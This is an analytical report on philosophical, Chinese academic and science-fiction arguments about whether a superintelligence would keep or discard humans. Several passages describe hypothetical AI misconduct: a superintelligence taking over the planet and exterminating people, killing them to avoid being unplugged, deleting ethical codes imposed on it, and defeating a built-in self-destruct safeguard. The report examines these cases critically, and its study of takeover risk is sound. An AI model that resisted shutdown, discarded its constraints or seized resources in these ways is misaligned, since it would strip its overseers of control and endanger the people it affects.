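# Arguments that humans would become useless to a superintelligence

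## What it means to be useless to a superintelligence

Some philosophers, scientists, entrepreneurs and novelists have argued that humans would become useless to a machine far more intelligent than they are. They ask why a machine that can do everything a person can do, better and more cheaply, would keep people. Several Chinese writers have pictured humans as ants, livestock or redundant parts. Writers in English have more often pictured them as raw material, trading partners, pets or specimens. The fates they describe range from extinction to comfortable captivity, but the writers all start from the same gap in ability.

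A superintelligence here means a machine intelligence that far exceeds humans in every intellectual function. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) describes something similar when he warns of a machine that overtakes humans in every respect and might rule, enslave or even exterminate them. Elsewhere in the essay he treats the word as another name for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can do. This is a weaker condition, and a machine that only equals people might still have a use for human help, much as people have a use for each other's.

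An unaligned superintelligence is one whose goals do not include human welfare, though they need not include harming humans either. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017) retells a well-known scenario in which a corporation gives the first superintelligence the innocent task of calculating pi. Although its goal does not mention people, the machine takes over the planet, eliminates the human race and turns the known universe into a computer that calculates pi ever more accurately. Such a machine "values" something only in the sense that the thing counts as better by its goals, and whether the machine feels anything is a separate question.

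### Use, regard, upkeep and threat

People who compare humans to ants or cattle tend to mix four considerations. *Use*, or instrumental value, is what humans can do for a superintelligence that it would otherwise have to do itself. *Regard*, or final value, is any value it places on humans for their own sake. *Upkeep* is the land, energy and matter that living humans take up and that could serve other ends. *Threat* is the harm humans could still do to its plans. This report uses these categories to sort the arguments, though the writers who make the comparisons do not.

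With one more term, the cost of getting rid of people, the device becomes a rough rule. A superintelligence that acts only on its goals keeps humans if

use + regard + cost of removal > upkeep + threat

and the machine's own goals set the size of every term. The cost of removal covers the effort and the risk that the attempt goes wrong. Upkeep depends on what the machine gives up by leaving resources to people, so the same population costs it less where energy is plentiful than where every joule has another purpose.

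Usefulness alone does not determine whether a superintelligence would keep humans. Many cats catch no mice, and their owners feed them for years. Forests supply timber and slow floods, but farmers clear them where the land would earn more as a field. In invented numbers, if a cat's use is 0, its owner's regard for it is 5 and the effort of removing it is 1, the reasons to keep it total 6, so it stays if its upkeep and threat total 3. A forest with a use of 10, no regard and a removal effort of 2 totals 12, so it goes if the land is worth 15 under crops. A proof that humans would be useless would therefore fix only one of the five terms in the comparison.

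Humans could be worse than a superintelligence at every task and still be useful to it, just as a slow assistant saves a fast employer some time. They would become useless only if the superintelligence gained nothing by delegating work to them, after accounting for the effort of instructing them and checking their work.

The terms of the rule are also linked. Humans who have weapons or control the power supply are harder to remove but more dangerous to leave in place. Human strength therefore adds to both sides of the rule, and it is not obvious in advance which side gains more. The answer may differ between people. A machine that needed ten thousand technicians would have a reason to keep them, but that reason would not protect the rest of humanity. A superintelligence might also take a course between keeping and removing people, such as confining them or letting their numbers fall.

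### Why the animals fare differently

A walker who steps on an ant has not judged it useless or anything else. She has no use or regard for it, and it takes up only a few millimetres of her path. Whether it lives depends on where her foot happens to land. Ants in a kitchen are equally useless, but the householder puts down poison because they get into the food.

Being highly useful does not guarantee an individual's safety. Farmers breed sheep by the million for what they yield, but because much of that yield is meat, most of the sheep are killed young.

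According to a remark often credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, superintelligent machines might keep humans as pets if they are lucky. People keep a pet because they care about it, but they still decide where it sleeps, whether it breeds and when the vet puts it down. They keep a workhorse mainly for its use, until an engine can do the work for less, as happened on farms and in city streets in the twentieth century. A horse can lose its usefulness this way without getting any weaker, because the alternative has improved.

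Much of the argument depends on which animal a writer compares humans to. Writers have already assumed that a superintelligence would have no regard for humans if they choose the ant, or some regard if they choose the pet. The comparison can illustrate the assumption, but the reader still needs a reason to accept it.

### Older versions of the comparison

The comparison of future humans to horses dates from 13 June 1863, when the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in the colony and later a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius"; it is reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In a mock-solemn tone, Butler applied the theory in *On the Origin of Species* to steam engines and watches. He suggested that machines develop according to their usefulness to people, much as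 animals develop by natural selection. People keep improving the machines that serve them best, so they are breeding their own successors. Butler predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler did not expect this to make people less comfortable. He argued that people generally treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines will depend on people in the same way. Machines will need humans to feed them, repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, reproduce them, though they cannot eat humans as humans eat sheep. If every animal in Great Britain died and the country could not trade with anyone, he wrote, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would be as badly off or worse.

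All of this protection depends on humans being useful to machines, and Butler saw that it might end. He argued that machines depend on humans to reproduce only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day very remote but possible, since people would like nothing better than machines that make machines, and he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He ends his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

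Two years later, in a second piece for the same newspaper, Butler argued instead that machines are extra limbs of the human body, and that it is a mistake to treat them as creatures with a future of their own. He compared a railway train to a pair of boots that many people own together. If he is right, humans can be neither useful nor useless to machines, because a limb has no goals. This argument works well for a steam engine but is less convincing for an "unaligned" system, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* returns to the comparison with the horse and the dog and adds a worry about dignity, that many people seem ready to accept such a dishonourable future because they expect to be treated well.

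The main source in English for the comparison with insects is the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He set out his fears in *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2001), when he led a group at Utah State University that designed "artificial brains". He called a godlike machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and wrote that artilects might become so superior that human survival would be to them "a matter of supreme indifference". He observed that people swat a mosquito without stopping to think that no twentieth-century scientist could have built one, and that they tread on ants in the forest and wash spiders down the plughole. He asked who could say that artilects would not take the same attitude to people.

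De Garis presented this as a risk, not a forecast. He answered the objection that artilects would respect humans as their parents by saying that they might, but that nobody could be certain. His mosquito example does show that intricacy alone doesn't make people value a creature. But people kill the mosquito because it bites, whereas they step on the ant because they aren't paying attention. Exterminating a threat is different from being indifferent to it, and a truly indifferent machine might neither help nor harm people who were out of its way.

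De Garis made the comparison before his main years in China. According to Norm Nason's interview *Hugo de Garis* (2007), he moved there in 2006 and became a professor at Wuhan University, and a Chinese edition of his book came out in 2007. He then went to Xiamen University to direct a project that *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes as a four-year plan, from 2008 to 2011, to build the country's first artificial brain. By June 2012 he was the former director of Xiamen's Artificial Brain Lab, according to Nikola Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012).

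*The Artilect War*, a short conference paper de Garis wrote in Xiamen, compares the processing rate of the human brain with those of possible future machines. He estimates that the brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections that carry at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. He estimates that a hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom could handle 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> times as many as the brain, and that a machine the size of an asteroid could handle 10<sup>52</sup>, or 10<sup>36</sup> times as many.

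These are raw processing speeds, and de Garis adds that the device would become godlike only if neuroscience showed how to make it intelligent. If it did, a gap of that size would make humans less useful to the machine, less able to threaten it and easier to remove. It would not change the machine's regard for humans, because a ratio of speeds contains no information about goals. The paper allows for both contempt and indifference. Opponents of building artilects fear that the machines will see humans as "grossly inferior pests", and their best hope is that artilects will leave the planet in search of bigger things and ignore the humans on it.

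Harari's phrase "useless class" comes from a different worry, about work. He argues that organisms, including humans, are algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation comes out the same whether the abacus is made of wood or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that machines will never match. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that organisms are algorithms, which many philosophers would dispute. Even if that claim is true, the argument shows only that machines could match humans in principle, and doesn't show when they will be cheaper than people.

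Harari also makes the more practical argument that specialisation has made workers easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely hard to build, because hunter-gatherers had to master so many skills. A taxi driver does one narrow job, and a machine only has to do that job better. The result could be a mass of people without economic, political or even artistic value, who would be unemployable as well as unemployed.

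These people are useless to an economy, however, which other humans may still run. Harari thinks society will probably be able to feed them without any effort on their part, but he doubts that the liberal belief in the sacredness of human life would survive if they spent their days in virtual worlds. He separately reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's darker warning that a superintelligence might exterminate humankind for fear that people would pull its plug, or in pursuit of some goal of its own, rather than because humans were useless.

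Idle people may also come to seem dangerous to those who support them. At a public discussion in July 2017, reported by the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017), a personnel manager described a solar-panel factory in Hangzhou where robot arms had helped cut a workshop from more than 300 people to 80. The historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan replied that the story showed both a gain in efficiency and a possible loss of human worth. Some expect people without work to live more comfortably or create things, he said, but they could also spend their unlimited time building up discontent, and so endanger social stability. Such discontent would threaten a superintelligence only to the extent that people could still act on it.

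The Chinese debate grew after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen in May 2017. Han described the victories of AlphaGo's self-taught successor, AlphaGo Zero, as a shock, at least on the surface, to humanity's sole intellectual supremacy.

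## Zhao Tingyang, He Huaihong and Zeng Yi on what humans would be to a superior intelligence

The Go victories that shocked Han did not impress Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He writes that AlphaGo Zero can beat anyone but is "nothing more than an interesting robot". In his view, every machine surpasses people at its job, which is why people build machines. He says the same of self-driving cars, AI doctors and even a future robot with many skills, which he would welcome as a new source of labour. Yet he also thinks a superintelligence could end human existence, so the danger he sees must come from something other than superior ability.

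Zhao set out his worries in a long 2018 essay, which Jeffrey Ding presented in English translation in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* under the headline "The Bostrom of China?" According to Ding, Zhao lists four near-term worries (a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons) and treats superintelligence separately, as a long-term risk to human existence. Zhao returned to the subject in a short 2022 book. Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains that the "myth" in the book's title is the arrival of a superintelligence that unseats humans as the subjects of their world, and the "elegy" is for what then happens to them.

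### From a better tool to a new legislator

Zhao begins with medieval scholars, who studied plants, animals and stars to understand God. This led them to study humans, the most remarkable of God's creatures. Later philosophers such as Descartes and Kant made the human being an independent subject who gives laws to the world. If neither God nor nature decides what a human is, people can decide for themselves, and Zhao sees education, eugenics, gene editing and AI as successive attempts to do so. He expects the modern search for mastery to produce beings that topple human mastery, just as the religious search for knowledge produced the thinkers who toppled religion.

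He then distinguishes a technological upgrade, which makes a thing better at what it already does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher type of being. Many viruses, fish and reptiles, for example, have evolved to near perfection without becoming anything else. In his view, today's AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules. The existential upgrade would come with a "super-Turing machine" that could reflect on its own rules and change them. Zhou reports that such a machine could rewrite both its programs and society's norms to suit its own needs. It might do so by inventing a universal language, as expressive as human speech, in which it could reinterpret and redefine every existing program.

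Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans set the terms of existence because only they can reflect on rules and make new ones.
2. A machine that merely outperforms them works within rules that people made, and so leaves their position intact.
3. A machine that can reflect on its own rules can also make rules.
4. If it is far more powerful than humans, its rules will prevail over theirs.
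5. Humans then no longer set the terms of existence, however well the machine treats them.

The last clause is the most relevant to uselessness. Zhao argues that even a kind superintelligence would be an overlord, and that people would have lost both their sovereignty and their "metaphysical value", leaving them "able to subsist but spiritually bereft". He compares building a self-aware superintelligence to the creation story, in which God makes beings with free will and cannot fully control them. God could take that risk because he remained infinitely stronger than his creatures, whereas humans would be making free beings stronger than themselves.

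The rule for when a superintelligence would keep humans covers only survival, so it leaves out this loss. On Zhao's account, people could survive for any of the reasons the rule lists and still lose what he cares about.

The second step is open to doubt. Zhao holds that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful, but one of his own examples counts against this claim. He writes that a Turing machine asked for the last digit of pi will calculate forever, while a person would see that the task is hopeless and drop it. He offers this as a sign of the machine's closed mind. The pi-calculating machine in the scenario that Harari retells doesn't drop its task either, and it does not reflect on itself or want freedom. If that scenario is possible, a machine with great ability can be dangerous long before any existential upgrade.

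Zhao also doubts that a Turing machine could make the upgrade unaided. He compares it to a mathematical system, which proves one theorem after another but never examines itself until someone like the logician Kurt Gödel forces it to. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms a machine could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. The comparison is loose, because Gödel built his statement from the system's own arithmetic by coding formulas as numbers, and programmers have long written programs that inspect and change their own code. This kind of self-reference is far from self-awareness, but it shows that fixed rules can apply to themselves. The example of pi is also dated, since a current chatbot will normally answer that pi has no last digit.

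### What kind of worth humans would lose

The fifth step treats a loss of sovereignty as a loss of worth. This holds only if sovereignty gave people their worth, and Zhao himself criticises that idea. He attributes to Confucius a different definition, by which an organism counts as human if and only if it recognises other people as human. People living under a machine's rule could still recognise each other as human, so by this definition the machine's arrival alone would take nothing essential from them.

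Other Chinese philosophers find it easier to imagine humans ranking below other beings. Song (2021), the editor of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection of essays by nine philosophers, observes that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not give humanity a supreme position in the universe. Song thinks this helps to explain why the existential risks of AI have caused less panic in China than in the West. Song's introduction mentions a suggestion by one contributor, Fei Gai, that digital beings might simply join the immortals of Daoist religion. People who believe in gods and immortals already think of themselves as outranked, and few of them conclude that their lives are worthless. This shows that people can live with a lower rank, but it gives them no assurance about how the higher beings would behave.

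Zhao also has an argument, about AI in general, that threatens human worth even on the Confucian definition. He expects that if a technological system supplied every service, people would become redundant to one another and lose interest in each other's company. He is fairly relaxed about unemployment, because earlier technological revolutions destroyed jobs in production but created others in services and knowledge. But he thinks the experience of working and dealing with other people is irreplaceable. Without it, he expects that only entertainment would remain and life would become monotonous.

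In this scenario humans become useless to each other. This doesn't require the machine to have any opinion of them, so even a system with no self-awareness could cause it. It is harder to say whether one would. Chess players still look for human opponents decades after computers became stronger than all of them, which suggests that people want company for more than the services it provides. But many families and villages have held together partly because their members could not manage alone, and nobody knows how much of their affection would remain if they no longer needed each other.

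### Whether to give the machine human values

Zhao objects to the obvious remedy of making the machine fond of people, which would give it regard for them. He considers this the most dubious branch of AI research. He calls humans the most dangerous creatures on earth, because their desires give them reasons to do evil and their values let them justify it. A machine with a human-like inner life would inherit those desires and values.

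Zhao sees particular problems with giving a machine an ethical code. People disagree about values, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose or despise those who held another, and it could worsen human conflicts by joining them. A self-aware superintelligence would also put its own interests first. Finding that the code restricted its freedom and benefited only humans, it would delete the code much as people delete a computer virus. Zhao therefore hopes that any superintelligence that does arrive will have no emotions or values. He likens such a mind to the Buddha nature, and recalls that the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West* stopped being a danger to heaven only when he attained Buddhahood.

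These two thoughts are hard to reconcile. A machine deletes the code because it wants to be free, but a machine with no values would not want freedom either. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring, because they would be worse off if it stopped. A mother would not take a pill that made her indifferent to her children, even if it made her life freer. Zhao's objection is strongest against rules that outsiders have added to a machine with other goals. It is weaker against a machine whose basic goals include human welfare, although engineers may not know how to build one.

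The idea of a mind without values is attractive because such a mind would not be hostile to humans. But a superintelligence that builds or runs anything must act on some goal, and people might obstruct that goal.

### Abundant energy, a detonator and a world order

Ding lists the conditions Zhao thinks humanity would need for a safe superintelligence. The first is practically boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and the machine do not compete for resources. Zhao also mentions stable nuclear fusion, and he extends the point beyond energy to living space in general.

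This condition lowers people's upkeep without making them useful. Suppose, in invented numbers, that humans have no use to a superintelligence, that it has no regard for them, and that the effort of getting rid of them counts as 2 against doing so. If energy is scarce, their upkeep might count as 6 and the threat they pose as 1, so the reasons for removal total 7 and outweigh the effort. If energy is almost free, their upkeep might fall to 0.5. The reasons for removal then total only 1.5, and the machine leaves them alone, though they are as useless as before. By putting this condition first, Zhao in effect concedes that uselessness is only part of the danger, and that useless people are at risk chiefly when they also take up something the machine could use.

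Abundance offers humans only limited protection, because it does not reduce the threat they pose or make them harder to remove. Energy is also abundant only relative to a purpose, and a machine with an unlimited goal could find a use for any finite supply.

Zhao's second condition is a self-destruct mechanism, a program that destroys the AI if it tries to alter its own programming or remove the mechanism. He names it after Gödel because he hopes to build it around a logical gap that even a machine able to reflect on itself could not close. He admits that this is a philosophical fancy, and the mathematics gives it little support. Gödel's theorem shows that some statements cannot be proved within a given system, which does not imply that some software cannot be altered by a human or artificial engineer. The trigger would also be hard to define, because a machine that learns from experience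 changes itself all the time. And a machine that could not edit its own program might build a second machine without the mechanism.

Zhao himself warns that a machine capable of self-reflection might find an unforeseen way to crack the program. The machine might also malfunction and try to destroy itself when humans depended on it for everything, in which case the safety device would bring down civilisation too. He concludes that no design is foolproof, that humans can stay in control only if the machine's intelligence remains flawed, and that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

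Zhao's third condition is a world political order that could enforce such a prohibition. He bases it on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea of the whole world as one political community. It is meant to keep choices that are reasonable for each person or country from adding up to a result that is unreasonable for humanity. For example, one country may gain from building a powerful AI even if everybody would be safer without it. Zhao thinks ethical appeals are too weak to stop this once money, technology and power have combined. His world order would therefore put avoiding mutual harm before pursuing separate gains. It would also count a change as an improvement only if everyone benefits, whereas economists usually require only that somebody gains and nobody loses.

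Zhao also wants a new politics because the rich and powerful may keep longer lives and higher intelligence for themselves, and the hopeless majority may prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. He thinks such wars could destroy humanity before any superintelligence could. But a world government strong enough to stop every dangerous laboratory would itself hold enormous power, and Zhao acknowledges that humans have not yet created the kind of politics he wants.

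Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes up Zhao's vocabulary in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Analysis", 2025), which disputes the common picture that narrow AI grows smoothly into general AI and then into superintelligence. Zhao's phrase "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) refers to a revolution in the way people exist that follows when an invention opens up a new possible world. Yang thinks the phrase suits AI in general but sounds too gradual for a superintelligence, which would be a new agent in its own right. He proposes a "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃), after the leap of faith that Kierkegaard found in the story of Abraham and Isaac. He suggests that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally, checking as they go, but may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

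Yang also predicts that the Gödel bomb would fail. He would prefer a superintelligence that took humanity as its highest end and would sacrifice itself for that end by switching itself off when people asked. He also hopes for a kind of contract under which humans and machines do each other no harm and both develop further through their dealings. But a machine that takes humanity as its highest end already has regard for people, and Zhao worries about a machine that lacks it. In a follow-up article, *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), Yang (2026) goes further and allows that a superintelligence might be able to solve problems of existence itself.

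### The argument from the treatment of animals

Zhao's argument depends on what a self-aware machine would be able to do. A different argument uses the way humans have treated other animals as evidence of what such a machine would actually do. This argument concerns the relations between humans, animals and machines, a subject the Chinese ethicist He Huaihong has written about. The version below is the general argument, not a summary of his essays.

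Humans are slower than horses and weaker than bears, but they gained power over both through intelligence, which let them plan, make tools and cooperate in large groups. They used that power for their own purposes, taming some species, eating others and ignoring the rest, and they seldom considered what the animals wanted. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over humans, so it might treat them the same way.

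This argument goes further than the comparisons with mosquitoes and horses in Butler and de Garis because it appeals to historical evidence. Humans are the only species known to have gained such an advantage in intelligence, and they have treated most other species badly. People who expect a superior mind to be gentle have to explain why humans have not been.

How well humans' treatment of animals predicts a superintelligence's treatment of humans depends on why humans behaved as they did. Farmers raise chickens in crowded sheds because people want cheap meat and eggs, and hunters have killed animals for fur, ivory and sport. These wants come from human bodies and vanity, and a machine that does not eat or dress need not share them. Much of the deliberate cruelty therefore gives little reason to expect the same from a superintelligence. But billions of chickens are alive because people eat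 them, and a machine that wanted nothing humans provide would also lack that motive for keeping humans in existence.

Wild animals, by contrast, can be harmed by people who have no interest in them. A company that clears a forest to plant oil palms wants the land and has no use for the orangutans who live there, as food or as anything else. A dam can wipe out a population of river fish although its builders bear the fish no ill will. This part of the precedent applies to machines much more easily, since any agent with large projects may want land, energy or materials that others depend on. Zhao's first condition is meant to prevent this kind of competition.

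People also treat animals in very different ways. They run both factory farms and nature reserves, and the same person may pay for a dog's operation and eat pork. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs, but the two animals lead very different lives because people want different things from them. A gap in intelligence gives the stronger party power over the weaker one, but it doesn't determine how that power will be used. Human history supports this, since conquerors have enslaved and killed people who were just as intelligent as they were.

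A story in the *Mencius* shows how uneven compassion can be. King Xuan of Qi sees a man leading an ox away to be killed so that its blood can consecrate a bell. The king cannot bear the animal's terror and tells the man to spare it. Asked whether to abandon the ceremony, he says to use a sheep instead. Mencius takes the king's pity for the ox as proof that he has a compassionate heart, and explains that he spared the ox but not the sheep because he had seen only the ox. If a superintelligence's compassion were similarly uneven, people's safety would depend on whether it happened to notice them.

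Humanity is a single case, and its attitudes come from an evolutionary history that no machine shares. A machine could still pick up some of those attitudes, because developers train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing. That possibility makes the precedent stronger than a comparison between two unrelated species would be. It also weakens any confident forecast, because human writing contains conflicting attitudes toward eating animals.

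The precedent best supports a narrower claim, that once one party has enough of an advantage, the other's fate depends on what the stronger party wants. Giant pandas have benefited more from human attention than many other wild animals have, but they still have no say in how much forest people leave for them. This narrower claim is close to Zhao's view that humans would lose their sovereignty even if they were treated kindly. Unlike the prediction of cruelty, it does not require the machine to share any human appetite.

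### Zeng Yi and the question of deserving protection

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also starts from uncertainty about what a superior intelligence would want. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says people hope for a "super-altruistic" superintelligence but could get a "super-malevolent" one. He expects it to be a life-like entity with its own consciousness, whose thoughts and actions humans would often not understand. Even without malevolence, a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error.

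Zeng doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the current method of teaching values, would work on a superintelligence. In this method, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Zeng would like a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that it has its own morality and does more than comply with rules. He agrees with Zhao that a superintelligence is unlikely to respect values that people impose on it. But Zhao hopes for a machine with no values, while Zeng, in China Daily, hopes for one with better values than people could install. They disagree about what a machine would come to value if left to develop, and neither has an example of a superintelligence that has developed this way.

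In an undated set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng sketches how this might happen. A machine would first perceive itself and tell itself from others, then learn to understand what others think and feel. From there he hopes to reach altruism and moral judgement. He points to his group's own experiments, including a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, a model of the illusion in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, and a robot model of pain. He describes the altruistic behaviour achieved so far as "very initial". The path is plausible as a research programme, but the way humans have treated animals is a reason for caution about where it leads. Humans have every capacity on Zeng's list and still built factory farms. Other motives often outweigh empathy. A machine might treat humans better than humans treat animals if it wanted nothing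 they could provide, and worse if it needed more space.

Zeng thinks humans must change as well as machines. He writes that alignment with human values is "not enough", that human values must adapt to a society shared with artificial beings, and that "we also need beneficial human". He expects changing humans to be harder, since people's minds evolve much more slowly than machines. He does not compare people to ants or livestock in the interview or the slides, but his demand that humans improve leads to the question of why a superintelligence would protect people who did not protect weaker creatures.

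Taken as a prediction, the question assumes a machine that cares about what people deserve. An indifferent machine would not punish human cruelty or reward kindness to pigs. A machine that did care would have to distinguish between people, since infants have harmed no animals and some adults have spent their lives protecting them. Destroying humanity for mistreating the weak would also be mistreating the weak, because humans would be weak compared with the machine.

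The question has more force if machines learn from example, as Song argues in her introduction. She says that AI programs exhibit human values and that the best chance of a friendly AI is for people to become more compassionate and serve as good role models. The record of human behaviour does contain many examples of the strong using the weak, along with the excuses they gave. How far a superintelligence trained on that record would follow those examples is an empirical question. Children sometimes imitate cruel parents and sometimes resolve never to be like them. Changing how eight billion people treat animals would also take far longer than changing which examples a developer uses in training.

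Many people defend the use of animals on the ground that humans are more intelligent. If greater intelligence gives a right to use less intelligent creatures, a superintelligence would have the right to use humans, and people who hold this view could not consistently object. They can avoid this conclusion by giving another reason for the strong to spare the weak, such as the capacity to suffer. That reason would still apply to humans however useless they became to a superintelligence, but it already applies to pigs and chickens.

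## Ants, insects and livestock in Liu Cixin's fiction

Liu Cixin, China's best-known science-fiction writer, has put humans in the place of those chickens. In the four works discussed here, a stronger species meets a weaker one and eats it, collects its poems, trades with it or tries to take its planet. The stronger species are aliens or dinosaurs, never AIs. The stories are relevant because Liu develops at length comparisons that other writers make in a sentence, and because Chinese writers on AI borrow from him. The writer Zhang Xiaoyu, for example, applies Liu's idea of the universe as a "dark forest" to AI. At a panel discussion in March 2026, published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Gravity of Reality and the Boundaries of Imagination") (Mi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the technology investor Mi Lei used Liu's novella *The Wandering Earth* to frame the choice between keeping a human civilisation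 and continuing it in silicon.

At the same convention, Liu called science fiction the thought experiment a civilisation has to carry out before it sets off into the universe, according to the newspaper digest *中国科幻产业的未来赛道在哪儿* (2026) ("Where Is the Future Track of China's Science Fiction Industry?"). A story can show what follows once a stronger species wants something, but it isn't evidence of what a real one would want, because the author chooses what the fictional species wants.

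### Humans as poultry

"The Devourer" came out in the magazine *Science Fiction World* in November 2002, according to an encyclopedia article on *Devourer*. An alien crystal warns Earth that a power called the Devourer is coming, and a huge reptilian envoy then arrives to address the world's heads of state. The envoy's people are dinosaurs who rear humans for meat. *The Poetry Cloud* (Liu, 2012) returns to them as they leave the solar system with 1.2 billion humans on board, after plundering it for two centuries.

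The farmed humans live comfortably, with grassland, dances and plentiful dinners. They drink liquor because it improves their meat. The breeders let a poet named Yiyi teach classical literature because his lessons calm the students and give them a special flavour. But the dinosaurs have no reason to preserve human abilities that don't improve the meat. Their ambassador, Big-tooth, recalls that a man he ate at dinner had answered "Atoms!" when asked what the atomic bomb had been made of.

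These people, like the chickens, are kept alive because they are useful as food. A machine that does not eat would need some other reason to keep humans as livestock.

A far more powerful being later makes the dinosaurs a similar offer. It proposes to move them across the galaxy to a civilisation that would rear them as poultry, with plenty of food and a jolly life. They refuse angrily, go to war and nearly all die. The humans go free, but most are miserable because they will have to grow their own food. The dinosaurs would have shared Zhao's fear of losing sovereignty to a kind overlord, but most of the farmed humans no longer miss their own sovereignty.

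### A god who keeps the poems

"The Poetry Cloud", also translated as "Cloud of Poems", first appeared in March 2003, according to Inventaire's *The Poetry Cloud*. Its central character is a god made of pure energy who travels the universe collecting art. Big-tooth brings the god a gift, the poet Yiyi. The god finds humans disgusting and orders Big-tooth to throw Yiyi into an incinerator, but then sheets of classical Chinese verse fall from Yiyi's clothes. The god has never seen so much feeling expressed in so few symbols.

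The god's interest does little to protect Yiyi. Once he has downloaded the dinosaurs' database of human culture, he tells Big-tooth to dispose of the poet after all. Yiyi survives because he shouts that the poems are unsurpassable, and the god, who believes technology can surpass anything, takes this as a challenge. A collector can value what people have made without valuing the people, especially once he has a copy. AI developers have already copied much of what humanity has written, so a superintelligence that admired this writing would not need living authors to keep it.

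The god grows a human body from Yiyi's genes, moves his memories into it and names himself Li Bai, after the Tang dynasty poet. He drinks, wanders in the mountains and writes verse for two months. He becomes an excellent poet but admits he has not surpassed the original. So he decides to write every possible poem in the classical forms, including those better than Li Bai's.

The size of the task is easy to work out for one short form. A quatrain with five characters to a line has 20 characters. If each of them can be any of 3,000 common characters, and grammar and metre do not matter, the number of possible quatrains is

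3,000<sup>20</sup> = 3<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>60</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>69</sup>

The god plans to store his poems in about 10<sup>57</sup> atoms, roughly the number in the whole solar system. Each atom would have to hold about 3.5 trillion of these quatrains, so Liu invents a quantum storage device that can do it. Quatrains with seven characters to a line have 28 characters and about 2.3 × 10<sup>97</sup> versions, far more than the 10<sup>80</sup> atoms that Big-tooth says are in the universe.

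A program of only two thousand lines can write the poems. The god puts out the sun, dismantles the planets and produces a glittering cloud of storage chips. He then weeps because he cannot find the good poems in it, having tried and failed to write software that recognises them. In Liu's story, judging poems remains hard even after producing them has become trivial, which suggests that humans might still be useful for their judgement when machines can produce everything. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, made a similar suggestion about AI at the 2026 panel when he named taste as the final core human skill.

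However, judgement would not help the god much if it were applied only after all the poems had been written. A reader who had assessed a trillion quatrains every second since the Big Bang would by now have read about one in every 10<sup>40</sup> of them. The historical Li Bai used his taste to guide each line as he wrote it, so he did not have to produce vast amounts of nonsense and discard most of it.

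The god can also judge poetry himself. In his human body he could tell that his own verses fell short of Li Bai's, and he has a favourite among the few dozen cloud poems about Yiyi that he has read. But he has no program that can judge poems quickly. If somebody wrote one, he would not need Yiyi's opinion. Developers already build crude programs of this kind, called reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They make mistakes and can pick up their raters' bad habits, but each improvement leaves less for a human judge to do. Liu preserves the human role by making such a program impossible to write, but gives no reason in the plot why it should be impossible.

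A better defence of human judges comes from the god's reply when Big-tooth urges him to delete the meaningless poems. The god says that nobody's approval settles what a poem means, and that time will decide. If he is right, later readers' responses help make a poem great, rather than just detecting a quality it already had. Yiyi demonstrates this with the first possible output, nineteen repetitions of "Ah" followed by one "Alas". He reads it as a lament for the shortness of life in an endless universe and declares it a masterpiece. A machine that wanted poems to matter to people would therefore need people, but only because it already cared about human responses. An indifferent machine would lose nothing if no readers were left.

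The destruction of the dinosaurs' home also shows that low upkeep does not guarantee survival. Big-tooth protests that his world is a negligible fraction of the sun's mass, so the god would lose almost nothing by sparing it. The god replies that the sun will take a long time to dismantle and he needs storage at once, so he uses the dinosaurs' matter because it is available sooner. For the humans he builds a hollow Earth with one per cent of the old planet's mass, or about three parts in a hundred million of the solar system's. By then he has spent many evenings drinking with Yiyi and seems fond of him, though he still calls him a bug. Because the humans' upkeep is so low, even a little regard for them is enough reason to keep them alive.

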